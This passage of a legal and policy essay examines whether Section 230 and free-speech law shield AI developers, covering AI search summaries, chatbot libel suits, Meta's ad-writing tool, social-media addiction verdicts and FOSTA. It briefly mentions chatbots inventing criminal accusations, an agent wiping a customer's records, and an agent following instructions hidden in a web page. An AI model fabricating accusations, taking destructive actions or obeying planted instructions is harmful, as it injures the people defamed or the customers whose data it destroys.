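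Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them, and fair-housing groups sued it for discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the court found Section 230 protected the company for what users wrote in an open text box about the roommate they wanted, even when it was discriminatory. But Section 230 did not protect the company for its search and email systems, which limited listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, because that discrimination resulted from the company's own design.

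The judges added the example of a website that edits a user's message. The website stays protected if it corrects the spelling, but it is liable for libel if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork," because the deletion created the libel.

If a company loses its Section 230 defense, the lawsuit continues and the company can still win. Roommates.com won its case in 2012, when the same court that had ruled against it on Section 230 decided that the housing laws do not govern the choice of a roommate.

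### Posts, feeds and snippets

A user's post is the plain case, because the user writes every word and the forum only stores and displays it.

In a ranked feed, users write the posts, but the company's software determines who sees them. Several federal appeals courts have kept the protection for such feeds. The Second Circuit reasoned in 2019 that Facebook's algorithms match posts to readers by "objective factors" that apply to any content. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to her. It held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the U.S. Supreme Court had said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Platforms had argued for that principle to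 defeat state laws on moderation, but the Third Circuit used it to limit TikTok's protection.

In Europe, too, a company can rank material by algorithm and remain a host. The EU's Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) that a marketplace loses Europe's conditional safe harbour for hosts if it takes an active role, for example by helping sellers to improve the presentation of their offers. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that YouTube did not take such a role merely because its software indexed videos and recommended them to users according to their tastes.

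To produce a search snippet, a company excerpts someone else's text as well as displaying it. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man searched for his own name and found a Google result that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. Google's software had removed spaces from the original text and changed its font. The court held that these edits did not materially contribute to the alleged libel, so Section 230 applied. Two trial courts have treated autocomplete the same way, reasoning that a suggested search term only shows what other people have connected with a name.

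### Summaries of search results

An AI summary replaces the extract with new sentences. Its provider can point to another definition in Section 230, which covers makers of software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that reorganise or translate it. A summary is a digest in the ordinary sense of the word.

Under the *Roommates.com* test, the result should depend on where the falsehood came from. If the software accurately condenses a false newspaper report, the newspaper supplied the libel. But if the software merges two people, it creates the falsehood itself. In 2023 a man sued Microsoft over a Bing summary that mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. That looks like the court's example in *Roommates.com* of a website that makes a user's message libelous by deleting the word "not". Microsoft's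 best answer would be *O'Kroley*, where Google was immune even though the false impression came from the way its software presented the source. Google, however, had written no sentences of its own.

The most thorough court ruling on this step comes from Germany. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its links. The overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating most of these claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

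PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning:

1. The overview answered in its own words and under its own headings, which a list of links does not do.
2. Its most damaging claims appeared in none of the sources. The article it cited first did not mention the publisher at all.
3. If Google were liable only as a search engine, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the cited websites had never made the accusation.

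The court therefore treated the text as Google's own content and denied it the safe harbour for hosts. It also rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI answers, observing that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to verify every link.

In *Zeran*, Wilkinson feared that services would have to investigate every complaint and would delete whatever anyone objected to. The Munich judges answered a similar worry from German case law by reasoning that a search engine cannot find out whether someone else's website is accurate, but it can compare its own summary with the pages the summary cites, without contacting anybody. Google had not done so even after the publisher complained by letter, email and Google's online form.

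Google said it would appeal and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). Other German courts have accepted that a company can be liable for what its AI produces. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds that courts in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm are converging, and expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in an appeal from Hamm.

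His account omits LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after the Munich case. A perfume company complained about AI-generated search content on imitations of its scents, and lost. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites and that the search engine only provides the technical framework. The firm prefers this approach because it expects wider liability to make providers remove too much.

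The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. The perfume company sued under trademark and competition law and had to show that the summary was Google's own commercial communication, while the publisher complained that Google had said false things about it. The Berlin court's description of a mere technical framework also fits the Munich facts poorly, because the software there had added accusations that its sources did not contain.

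### The chatbot's answer

A chatbot may answer without retrieving any page, so there may be no source to compare its words with. Those who would apply Section 230 to chatbots rely on the fact that a chatbot draws on patterns learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in March 2023 that ChatGPT was "entirely driven by third-party input". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, also argued that year that the protection should extend to generative AI. The *Roommates.com* idea of a neutral tool supports their position, since a chatbot produces libelous and harmless text by the same process of predicting the next word.

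The two legislators who wrote Section 230 disagree. Cox told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that if ChatGPT creates content that somebody later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", as Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* reports. Wyden took the same view. At a U.S. Supreme Court hearing that February, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, so Section 230 would not protect it. These statements do not bind a court. Gorsuch was thinking aloud in a case about YouTube's recommendations, which the Court decided without interpreting Section 230, and what legislators remember about a statute 27 years later is weak evidence of its meaning.

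The text of the statute supports them, though. The argument from training data is too broad, because a newspaper columnist also learned to write from other people's sentences, and nobody would call those people the providers of her column. The argument from the prompt works only if the prompt contains the accusation, and somebody who asks "What is Robby Starbuck known for?" has provided only a name. Miers has since changed her position, telling Reason that chatbots express their developers' own editorial framing and that the companies are at least partly creators of the results.

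In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A customer had relied on the chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. Treating a chatbot as the other "information content provider" under Section 230 rests on a similar idea. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that protecting the company for a chatbot's libels would deny the victim any recourse "against anyone", and the Munich court gave the same reason three years later. Section 230 always left the baker a defendant, at least in principle, because she could sue the person who wrote the post, but a chatbot's inventions have no such author.

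That seems to me the strongest reason not to apply this part of the internet model to AI, and it does not depend on a view about innovation.

### Starbuck v. Google

The American companies have mostly left Section 230 out of their defences. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI made about him between August and October 2025. The statements included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the January 2021 Capitol riot, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

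On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Her opinion does not discuss Section 230. Google had argued instead that Starbuck failed to show who had read the AI's statements about him, how they had harmed him, or that anybody at Google had acted with "actual malice". For its motion, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that either.

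The ruling is weaker than its headlines suggest, because a complaint in Delaware survives if its claims are possible, even if they are not probable. To show that other people had seen the falsehoods, Starbuck relied partly on output from Google's AI, which said that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he could not call the system consistently unreliable and then rely on its figure. Adams replied that she could not rule out the figure at such an early stage. It is not good evidence, since a chatbot that invents a criminal record can also invent a number.

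A Georgia court had already decided a similar case the other way. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over a false answer from ChatGPT. The court ruled for OpenAI after both sides had exchanged evidence, including the warnings ChatGPT had shown the person who received the answer. It did so without relying on Section 230.

### Text that the user dictates

Suppose the baker's rival asks a chatbot to write a post saying that she puts chalk in her flour, and then publishes it. The accusation comes from him, and the chatbot supplies the wording. Under *Roommates.com* this resembles correcting the spelling, so the company has a much better claim to protection than it has when a chatbot makes the accusation in answer to an innocent question.

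German copyright law makes a similar distinction. In a 2025 case brought by the music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics its model reproduced, because the company controlled the output. According to the editorial headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not if the prompts are simple.

Most real uses fall in between, because the user has an idea and the software adds to it. *Bouck v. Meta* is one such case. Swindlers used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to lure people into WhatsApp groups, where they persuaded them to buy nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company. The victims sued Meta, which offers advertisers a tool called Advantage+ Creative that writes new versions of an advertisement and alters its images. The victims counted at least 86 variations of the advertisements that misused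 the name and face of one well-known Wall Street analyst.

Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for northern California refused on 24 March 2026 to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. One of the several it produced began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such lines without a swindler's prompting, but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

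On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved much the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, and he held that tools for spreading content were neutral. In the two Meta cases, he therefore drew the line between host and speaker at the point where software starts to write content.

In *Bouck*, Seeborg had to assume that the victims' allegations were true, so he did not find that Meta had done anything. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the victims lost in June because of the same argument that had defeated Section 230. If Meta helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud, and a 1998 federal law bars such class actions under state law. In July, another judge in the same district dismissed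 two similar lawsuits on this ground.

### An agent's actions

Section 230 fits agents worst of all, because it blocks only claims that treat a company as the publisher or speaker of information. If an agent told to repair a program instead wipes a customer's records, the customer's complaint is about the deletion, not about anything published. *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019) is a loose precedent. The Ninth Circuit let a city penalise rental websites for processing bookings of unlicensed homes, reasoning that the duty concerned the transaction and not the listing, which a user had written.

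When an AI agent sends messages, they raise the same question as a chatbot's output about whether the company is a host or a speaker, but the user is less involved. A person who asks a chatbot for a draft normally reads it before sending it, while an agent may send an accusation to a stranger without the user ever seeing it. It would be hard to call the user the author of that message.

Lawyers can still disagree about which company should be liable, since one may have trained the model, a second built the agent on it and a third deployed it. An agent may also follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a web page, in which case an outsider did provide the harmful information. But the customer would probably sue because the agent was too easy to hijack, and Section 230 would have little bearing on that claim because it concerns a defective product.

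### Proposals to change the statute

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230's protection from any claim based on conduct that involved a service using or providing generative AI, but kept the separate protection for services that remove material in good faith. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

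The bill's wording covered more than statements that chatbots made up. A forum that let members tidy their posts with an AI tool could have lost its protection for a libel that a member wrote himself. Reason similarly objects that the right answer depends on the product, the safeguards and what the user did, and that a blanket exclusion would deter smaller companies. But courts may take a decade to settle the details, leaving victims and developers to guess how the law applies until then.

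Miers expects that generative AI will eventually need a new immunity, designed for text that a company and a user produce together. She finds it hard to justify liability where a company has taken reasonable precautions and the user deliberately gets round them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that the law may come to treat the model and its user as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. A rule like the one Miers describes would be a conditional safe harbour, closer to Europe's law of 2000 than to Section 230. It would also leave the company liable for the falsehood Starbuck's acquaintances received, if all they did was ask who he was.

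### Free speech as the likelier defence

The First Amendment protects speech against lawsuits as well as statutes, and AI companies have relied on it more readily than on Section 230. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 after months of intense conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google.

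The case did not decide anything about Section 230, although accounts differ on this. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for central Florida, never mentioned the statute in her 49-page order. She ruled on whether free speech protections barred the claims and whether the app counted as a product.

AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts the company's argument that courts had long dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. She drew on a concurring opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves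 its moderation to an AI model is still expressing a human choice.

The free-speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that assembling words into intelligible messages "is the essence of speech". Eric Goldman called Conway's doubt "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong" in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought she could reasonably have asked who was speaking, but not whether there was speech.

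Goldman is probably right about that. Readers still have an interest in an explanation of tax law when software wrote it, and a government that banned chatbots from criticising it would be censoring in the ordinary sense. Conway's order is also a weak precedent, because it was preliminary and the parties settled before any appeals court reviewed it.

Goldman also noticed that the company, by relying on its users' right to listen, avoided saying who had written the words. An AI company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own expression will find it hard to convince a later court that somebody else provided them, which is the problem TikTok faced.

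Even where output counts as speech, the First Amendment does not fully protect libel or fraud. Public figures such as Starbuck must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually need to prove only carelessness. Starbuck will have to show that the people at Google responsible for the statements, not the model itself, knew they were false or were reckless. He will probably rely on the complaints he sent before the 22 statements appeared. A company can therefore escape liability for the first falsehood about a public figure but may have to pay if it ignores a warning, which is close to the liability after notice that Wilkinson refused to impose on AOL.

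Wilkinson's worry about excessive deletion then applies to AI developers in a different form. A developer has no single post to remove, as a forum does, because the model may repeat the same falsehood in different words. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for libel. Such a filter protects the mayor, but it also blocks true statements about him and everyone who shares his name.

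Free-speech law also gives companies less protection against complaints about design. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained about the app itself, such as its failure to check ages and its use of human mannerisms, but not where she complained about the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app says. His objection is strong for the mannerisms, which are a style of writing, but much weaker for a missing button to report abuse.

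The defence is also likely to be slower than Section 230 has been. AOL won on the written pleadings, whereas a court deciding on actual malice may need emails, testimony and a trial. The gap narrowed a little in August 2026, when a Ninth Circuit panel held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a denial of Section 230 protection. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) criticises the ruling for forcing services into long and costly lawsuits.

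Free speech is a stronger defence against statutes that regulate what AI may produce. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material because it restricted too much satire and political comment. The defence is of little use to the developer of an agent that empties a bank account, because the transfer is not expression, even if the agent ordered it in words.

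## What went wrong on platforms, and how far the law was to blame

People who call light-touch regulation of the internet a mistake usually claim both that platforms did serious harm and that a different law would have prevented it. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. If social media made teenagers unhappy and would have done so under any statute Congress was likely to pass, its history is a poor guide to what Congress should do about AI. The best research is on mental health, which is also the subject of most of the lawsuits.

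### Joining Facebook and leaving it

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other American colleges in batches over the next two and a half years. In "Social Media and Mental Health" (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined those dates with a national survey of student health. They compared changes at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at those still waiting, the method Lerner used for cloud computing. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move the median student by about three percentiles. The economists put this at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

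The survey answers suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. Facebook had no ranked feed for most of this period and no "like" button throughout it. The study is therefore good evidence that a social network can harm students, but it can't show that infinite scroll or autoplay does. Any service that shows people how well their acquaintances seem to be doing may cause some of the same harm.

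Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users for "The Welfare Effects of Social Media" (2020) and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated had about an hour more free time a day, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy.

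Before the 2020 election, Allcott and many co-authors ran a much larger experiment, covering more than 35,000 people, with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They published the results in 2025. Leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations. For Instagram the figure was 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, though the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

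These experiments studied adults, while the lawsuits are mostly about children. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research on adolescents. It concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Some young people seemed to be harmed and others helped, for example by finding company they lacked at home or at school. Much of the research was correlational, so it could not establish whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used more social media. The committee asked for better access to the platforms' data.

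Small averages can mislead because they include people who use an app for ten minutes a day, and because they come mostly from experiments in which one person leaves and everybody else stays. In "When Product Markets Become Collective Traps" (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many of the American students they asked were using TikTok but would have preferred it not to exist. On average, the students wanted $59 to give it up for four weeks while their friends stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off it.

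Averages also obscure the worst cases. A man who uses Instagram to find a 14-year-old and blackmail her for sexual pictures certainly harms her, whatever the average effect on users' well-being.

According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta ran a study in 2020, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and then ended the project. Meta said the method was flawed. The result is close to what outside researchers found, so it barely changes estimates of the size of the effect, but the public didn't learn of it until five years later.

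There is good evidence that social media makes the average adult user slightly less happy, may affect some young women more, and exposes some children to grave harm. This evidence does not show that social media caused a collapse in teenagers' mental health, which is the popular version of the first claim.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at an early age. It was the first American case about social media addiction to reach a jury. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the algorithms that promote content, rather than on any particular post or video. They argued that the companies had built these features to hold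 users' attention and had put that goal ahead of users' safety.

Meta asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to set the verdict aside under Section 230. It argued that K.G.M. was addicted to material other people had posted and not to the platform itself, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused on 9 June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

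The verdict adds little to the scientific evidence. Jurors had to decide whether certain features were a substantial factor in one woman's illness, and they could be right about her even if their average effect on users is close to zero.

### Content and design

Section 230 shields platforms from claims about what people post, but not from every claim about how the platform is designed. Most of the litigation depends on this distinction between content and design.

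*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the clearest example of a claim about product design that Section 230 did not bar. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, hit a tree. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed over a photograph. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because Snap could have removed or changed the filter without altering anybody's messages. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen restated the test in the same court's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), under which Section 230 bars a claim if the company could meet the legal duty only by monitoring what third parties post.

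The test is harder to apply to a feed. In the federal litigation in California over social media addiction, which combines thousands of lawsuits, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims about infinite scroll and about algorithms that promote compulsive use because, in her view, Meta could fix those only by publishing less of other people's material. She let claims about weak parental controls and poor age checks proceed. In California state court, Judge Kuhl applied the same statute to largely the same apps but allowed jurors to consider infinite scroll, the best-known feature.

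Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the distinction between design and content is a trick. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) and a sequel a week later, he argues that plaintiffs' lawyers have gutted Section 230 without a repeal by relabelling editorial decisions as design defects. He has a point about causation. Endless scroll wouldn't hold people's attention if the posts didn't interest them, so content must be part of what keeps them on a platform.

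But the same posts can hold people for longer or shorter periods depending on how the app presents them. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed this in a 2023 study in *Science*, for which Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram than users with the ordinary ranked feed. (Their political attitudes did not measurably change, which is awkward for those who blame ranking for polarisation.)

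The distinction makes most sense when applied to remedies. Meta could stop sending a child notifications at three in the morning without knowing what they were about. To stop recommending videos about extreme diets, it would first have to identify them, and a duty to stop recommending them would give it a reason to delete recovery videos too. Infinite scroll is more like the notifications than Gonzalez Rogers allowed, because a feed that pauses after twenty posts can still show every post.

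Lawmakers have also begun to write design rules directly. California bars social media companies from giving children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge again refused to block that law in August 2026. The judge told the companies that algorithms that merely predict what a child will find interesting are not protected speech.

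### Immunity and defence

Meta tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before trial. American courts normally allow one appeal, at the end of a case, but make an exception for a defendant who has a right not to face trial. On 10 August 2026, Nguyen and two colleagues held that Section 230 gives no such right. It provides a defence to liability, which a company can raise again on appeal if it loses.

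Meta pointed to the words "no cause of action may be brought" in the statute. Nguyen read them as part of a clause about conflicting state laws and noted that Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit in other laws, such as one on charities' annuities. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have ruled directly on the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Nguyen did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers had drawn the line between content and design correctly.

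The ruling matters because lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Masnick argues that early dismissal is the statute's main benefit. He quotes the *Roommates.com* opinion, which warned that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that Meta can afford to fight such cases but smaller services will take down lawful posts to avoid them. Both somewhat overstate the change. A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case at the outset, and many judges will, but it can no longer appeal immediately if the judge refuses.

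### From $942 million to $42 billion

New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection law, and a jury there awarded $375 million on 24 March 2026. The state alleged that Meta had misrepresented how safe Instagram and Facebook were while exposing young users to sexual exploitation and damage to their mental health, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention, ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. The total of $942 million was less than six days' profit for Meta. The company had made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

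The sums then grew quickly. The first federal trial brought by states opened on 18 August, with four of them demanding $1.4 trillion, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). Eight days later Meta settled for $17 billion and promised stronger protection for children on both apps. The deal included 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement the judge approved covered only 29, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, possibly because the others were not parties to the federal case.

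A separate New Mexico case produced the largest figure. In September a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000, for a total of $219 billion, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

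Meta may still get that judgment reduced or overturned. If it stands, the settlement and the judgment will total $42 billion, or 70% of the company's 2025 profit. States won these sums with Section 230 still in force, mostly under general laws against deceptive and harmful business practices. This partly supports Thierer's premise that existing law can deal with new technology, though the states won roughly two decades after Facebook opened.

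### What happened when Congress narrowed Section 230

Congress has cut back Section 230's protection once, so we can see what a narrower law does. Backpage, a classified-advertising site, carried a large share of America's online prostitution advertisements, including some that offered trafficked children. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a lawsuit against it by three young women whom traffickers had sold through the site when they were girls. Congress responded with FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which became law on 11 April 2018. The Senate passed it by 97 votes to 2, with Wyden voting against.

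FOSTA made two main changes:

- It lifted Section 230's protection from certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.
- It created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

Platforms reacted within days of Congress passing FOSTA, before the president had signed it. Craigslist closed its entire personals section in March 2018, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people who had used that section were looking for a date, so the closure was the over-removal that Judge Wilkinson had predicted in *Zeran*.

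The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law in "Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions" (2021). It found that prosecutors had charged the new crime once in almost three years, partly because they had succeeded with older laws on racketeering and money laundering. One person had sought damages under the new provision, without success. The market for such advertisements had broken up and moved, often to sites hosted abroad. Police found it harder to gather tips and evidence, because foreign sites seldom answer American requests.

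The office could not separate the effect of FOSTA from that of Backpage's closure. Federal agents had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, using powers that Section 230 had never limited. The review also came too early to judge the civil claims. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit read FOSTA's exception for such claims narrowly, requiring victims to show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, which few can do.

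FOSTA is evidence against removing protection from a category of content, but it applies only partly to design claims. Meta can reduce its risk over notifications by sending fewer of them, without deleting what people post, which was the only way Craigslist could reduce its risk.

### A statute that was too broad

On this diagnosis, Congress made its mistake in 1996 by protecting companies from liability for what they carried, which left them little reason to make their services safe. This fits the cases of Backpage and Kenneth Zeran well, but it explains much less of the harm to mental health. Most of what makes teenagers unhappy on Instagram is lawful, such as a photograph of a party they missed, and nobody could have sued over it successfully even without Section 230. Teenagers in Europe use the same apps, although European law never gave hosts such broad protection.

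The diagnosis implies that Congress should grant AI developers no immunity, and should perhaps state that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed. In practice this would change less than it seems to, because the companies have mostly avoided relying on the statute to defend their models' answers.

### Courts that stretched it

Others think the statute was sound and that judges, beginning with *Zeran*, turned a modest protection for moderators into something close to general immunity. A Ninth Circuit judge took this view in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), writing that Congress had meant only to bring the traditional protection of distributors online. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, calls that theory a "bogus meme" and objects that it ignores the word "speaker", which the statute uses alongside "publisher".

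Whoever is right about 1996, a duty to act after notice would have helped Zeran and the baker, but not K.G.M., who had no unlawful post to report. The recent cases suggest a different criticism of the courts, which is that for about two decades few of them asked whether a claim concerned the product rather than the posts. If they had asked earlier, companies might have faced claims over design before a generation grew up with the apps.

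This diagnosis implies that if Congress protects AI developers from some lawsuits, it should specify in the statute whether the protection continues after a developer has been warned, whether it covers product defects, and whether it stops a lawsuit or only provides a defence. Congress left all three questions open in 1996, and thirty years later courts were still deciding the last one.

### The laws Congress did not pass

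A third group blames factors other than Section 230. Platforms earn money by collecting data on their users and selling those users' attention to advertisers, and the United States still has no general federal privacy law. Federal regulators also let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission sued over those purchases in 2020 and lost in November 2025, when a judge found that Meta was not a monopoly because it faced enough competition from TikTok and YouTube.

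New Mexico's $25 billion judgment against Meta fits the point about privacy. The state won because Meta had lied about what it did with data. A company that had collected the same data without making any promises about it would have been much harder to sue.

Yet Europe has had a strict privacy law, the GDPR, since 2018, and nobody has shown that it made teenagers there happier. Weak enforcement is part of the explanation, but the law also lets companies use a great deal of data. The argument that more competition would have helped is weaker still. TikTok competed with Instagram by offering a more absorbing feed, and Instagram copied it. More rivals would give users more choice, but some of the new apps would be harder to put down.

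If this diagnosis is right, a debate about AI that covers only liability would miss what matters most. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and a company that sells advertising has obvious uses for those conversations. Lawmakers who accept the diagnosis would regulate what developers may do with the conversations, and would examine the large technology companies' investments in AI developers before those relationships become hard to undo.

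### The case that the harm is overstated

Masnick rejects the premise that the other three share. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), he argues that experts keep rejecting the idea of addiction that the verdicts depend on. ITIF has long argued that Section 230's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Wyden still defends the statute but has also proposed a strict privacy law, so he belongs partly with the third group.

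The National Academies' review supports the law's defenders against the claim of a general crisis, and the effects of FOSTA support their warning about deleted speech. Their position is weaker on the sexual exploitation of children, a harm that does not depend on any theory of addiction. It also does not explain why protecting a small forum from lawsuits over its members' posts should require protecting Meta from lawsuits over its notifications.

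On this diagnosis, lawmakers should wait for good studies of chatbots before legislating against dependence on them, and should not treat a few terrible cases as typical. How long those studies take depends on researchers' access to the companies' data. Braghieri and his colleagues published their results eighteen years after Facebook opened.

But it does not imply a new immunity for AI developers. Masnick defends Section 230 because it puts liability on whoever created the unlawful material, not the intermediary. No one else writes what a chatbot makes up, so the same principle suggests that the company that built the chatbot should be liable.

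## Suing after harm or setting rules before it

Even if courts hold AI companies liable for what their models do, lawmakers still have to decide whether liability is enough. Light-touch policy is based on the assumption that it usually is. It relies on ex post liability, under which whoever caused a harm pays for it afterwards, usually because of a lawsuit. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful in advance. Ex ante rules instead specify the care a company must take, whether or not anyone would ever sue.

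Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when each approach does better in two papers that he circulated in 1983 and published in 1984. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), he made the choice depend on four conditions:

- Knowledge. If a company understands its own risks better than a regulator could, it will choose better precautions, so liability has the advantage. If the regulator knows more, a rule does better.
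- Ability to pay. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the part of the harm that exceeds its assets.
- The chance of a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may find out decades later. If a company has harmed a million people slightly, none of them may find it worthwhile to sue.
- Administrative costs. Courts deal only with cases in which somebody claims harm, while a regulator also has to check companies that would never have hurt anyone.

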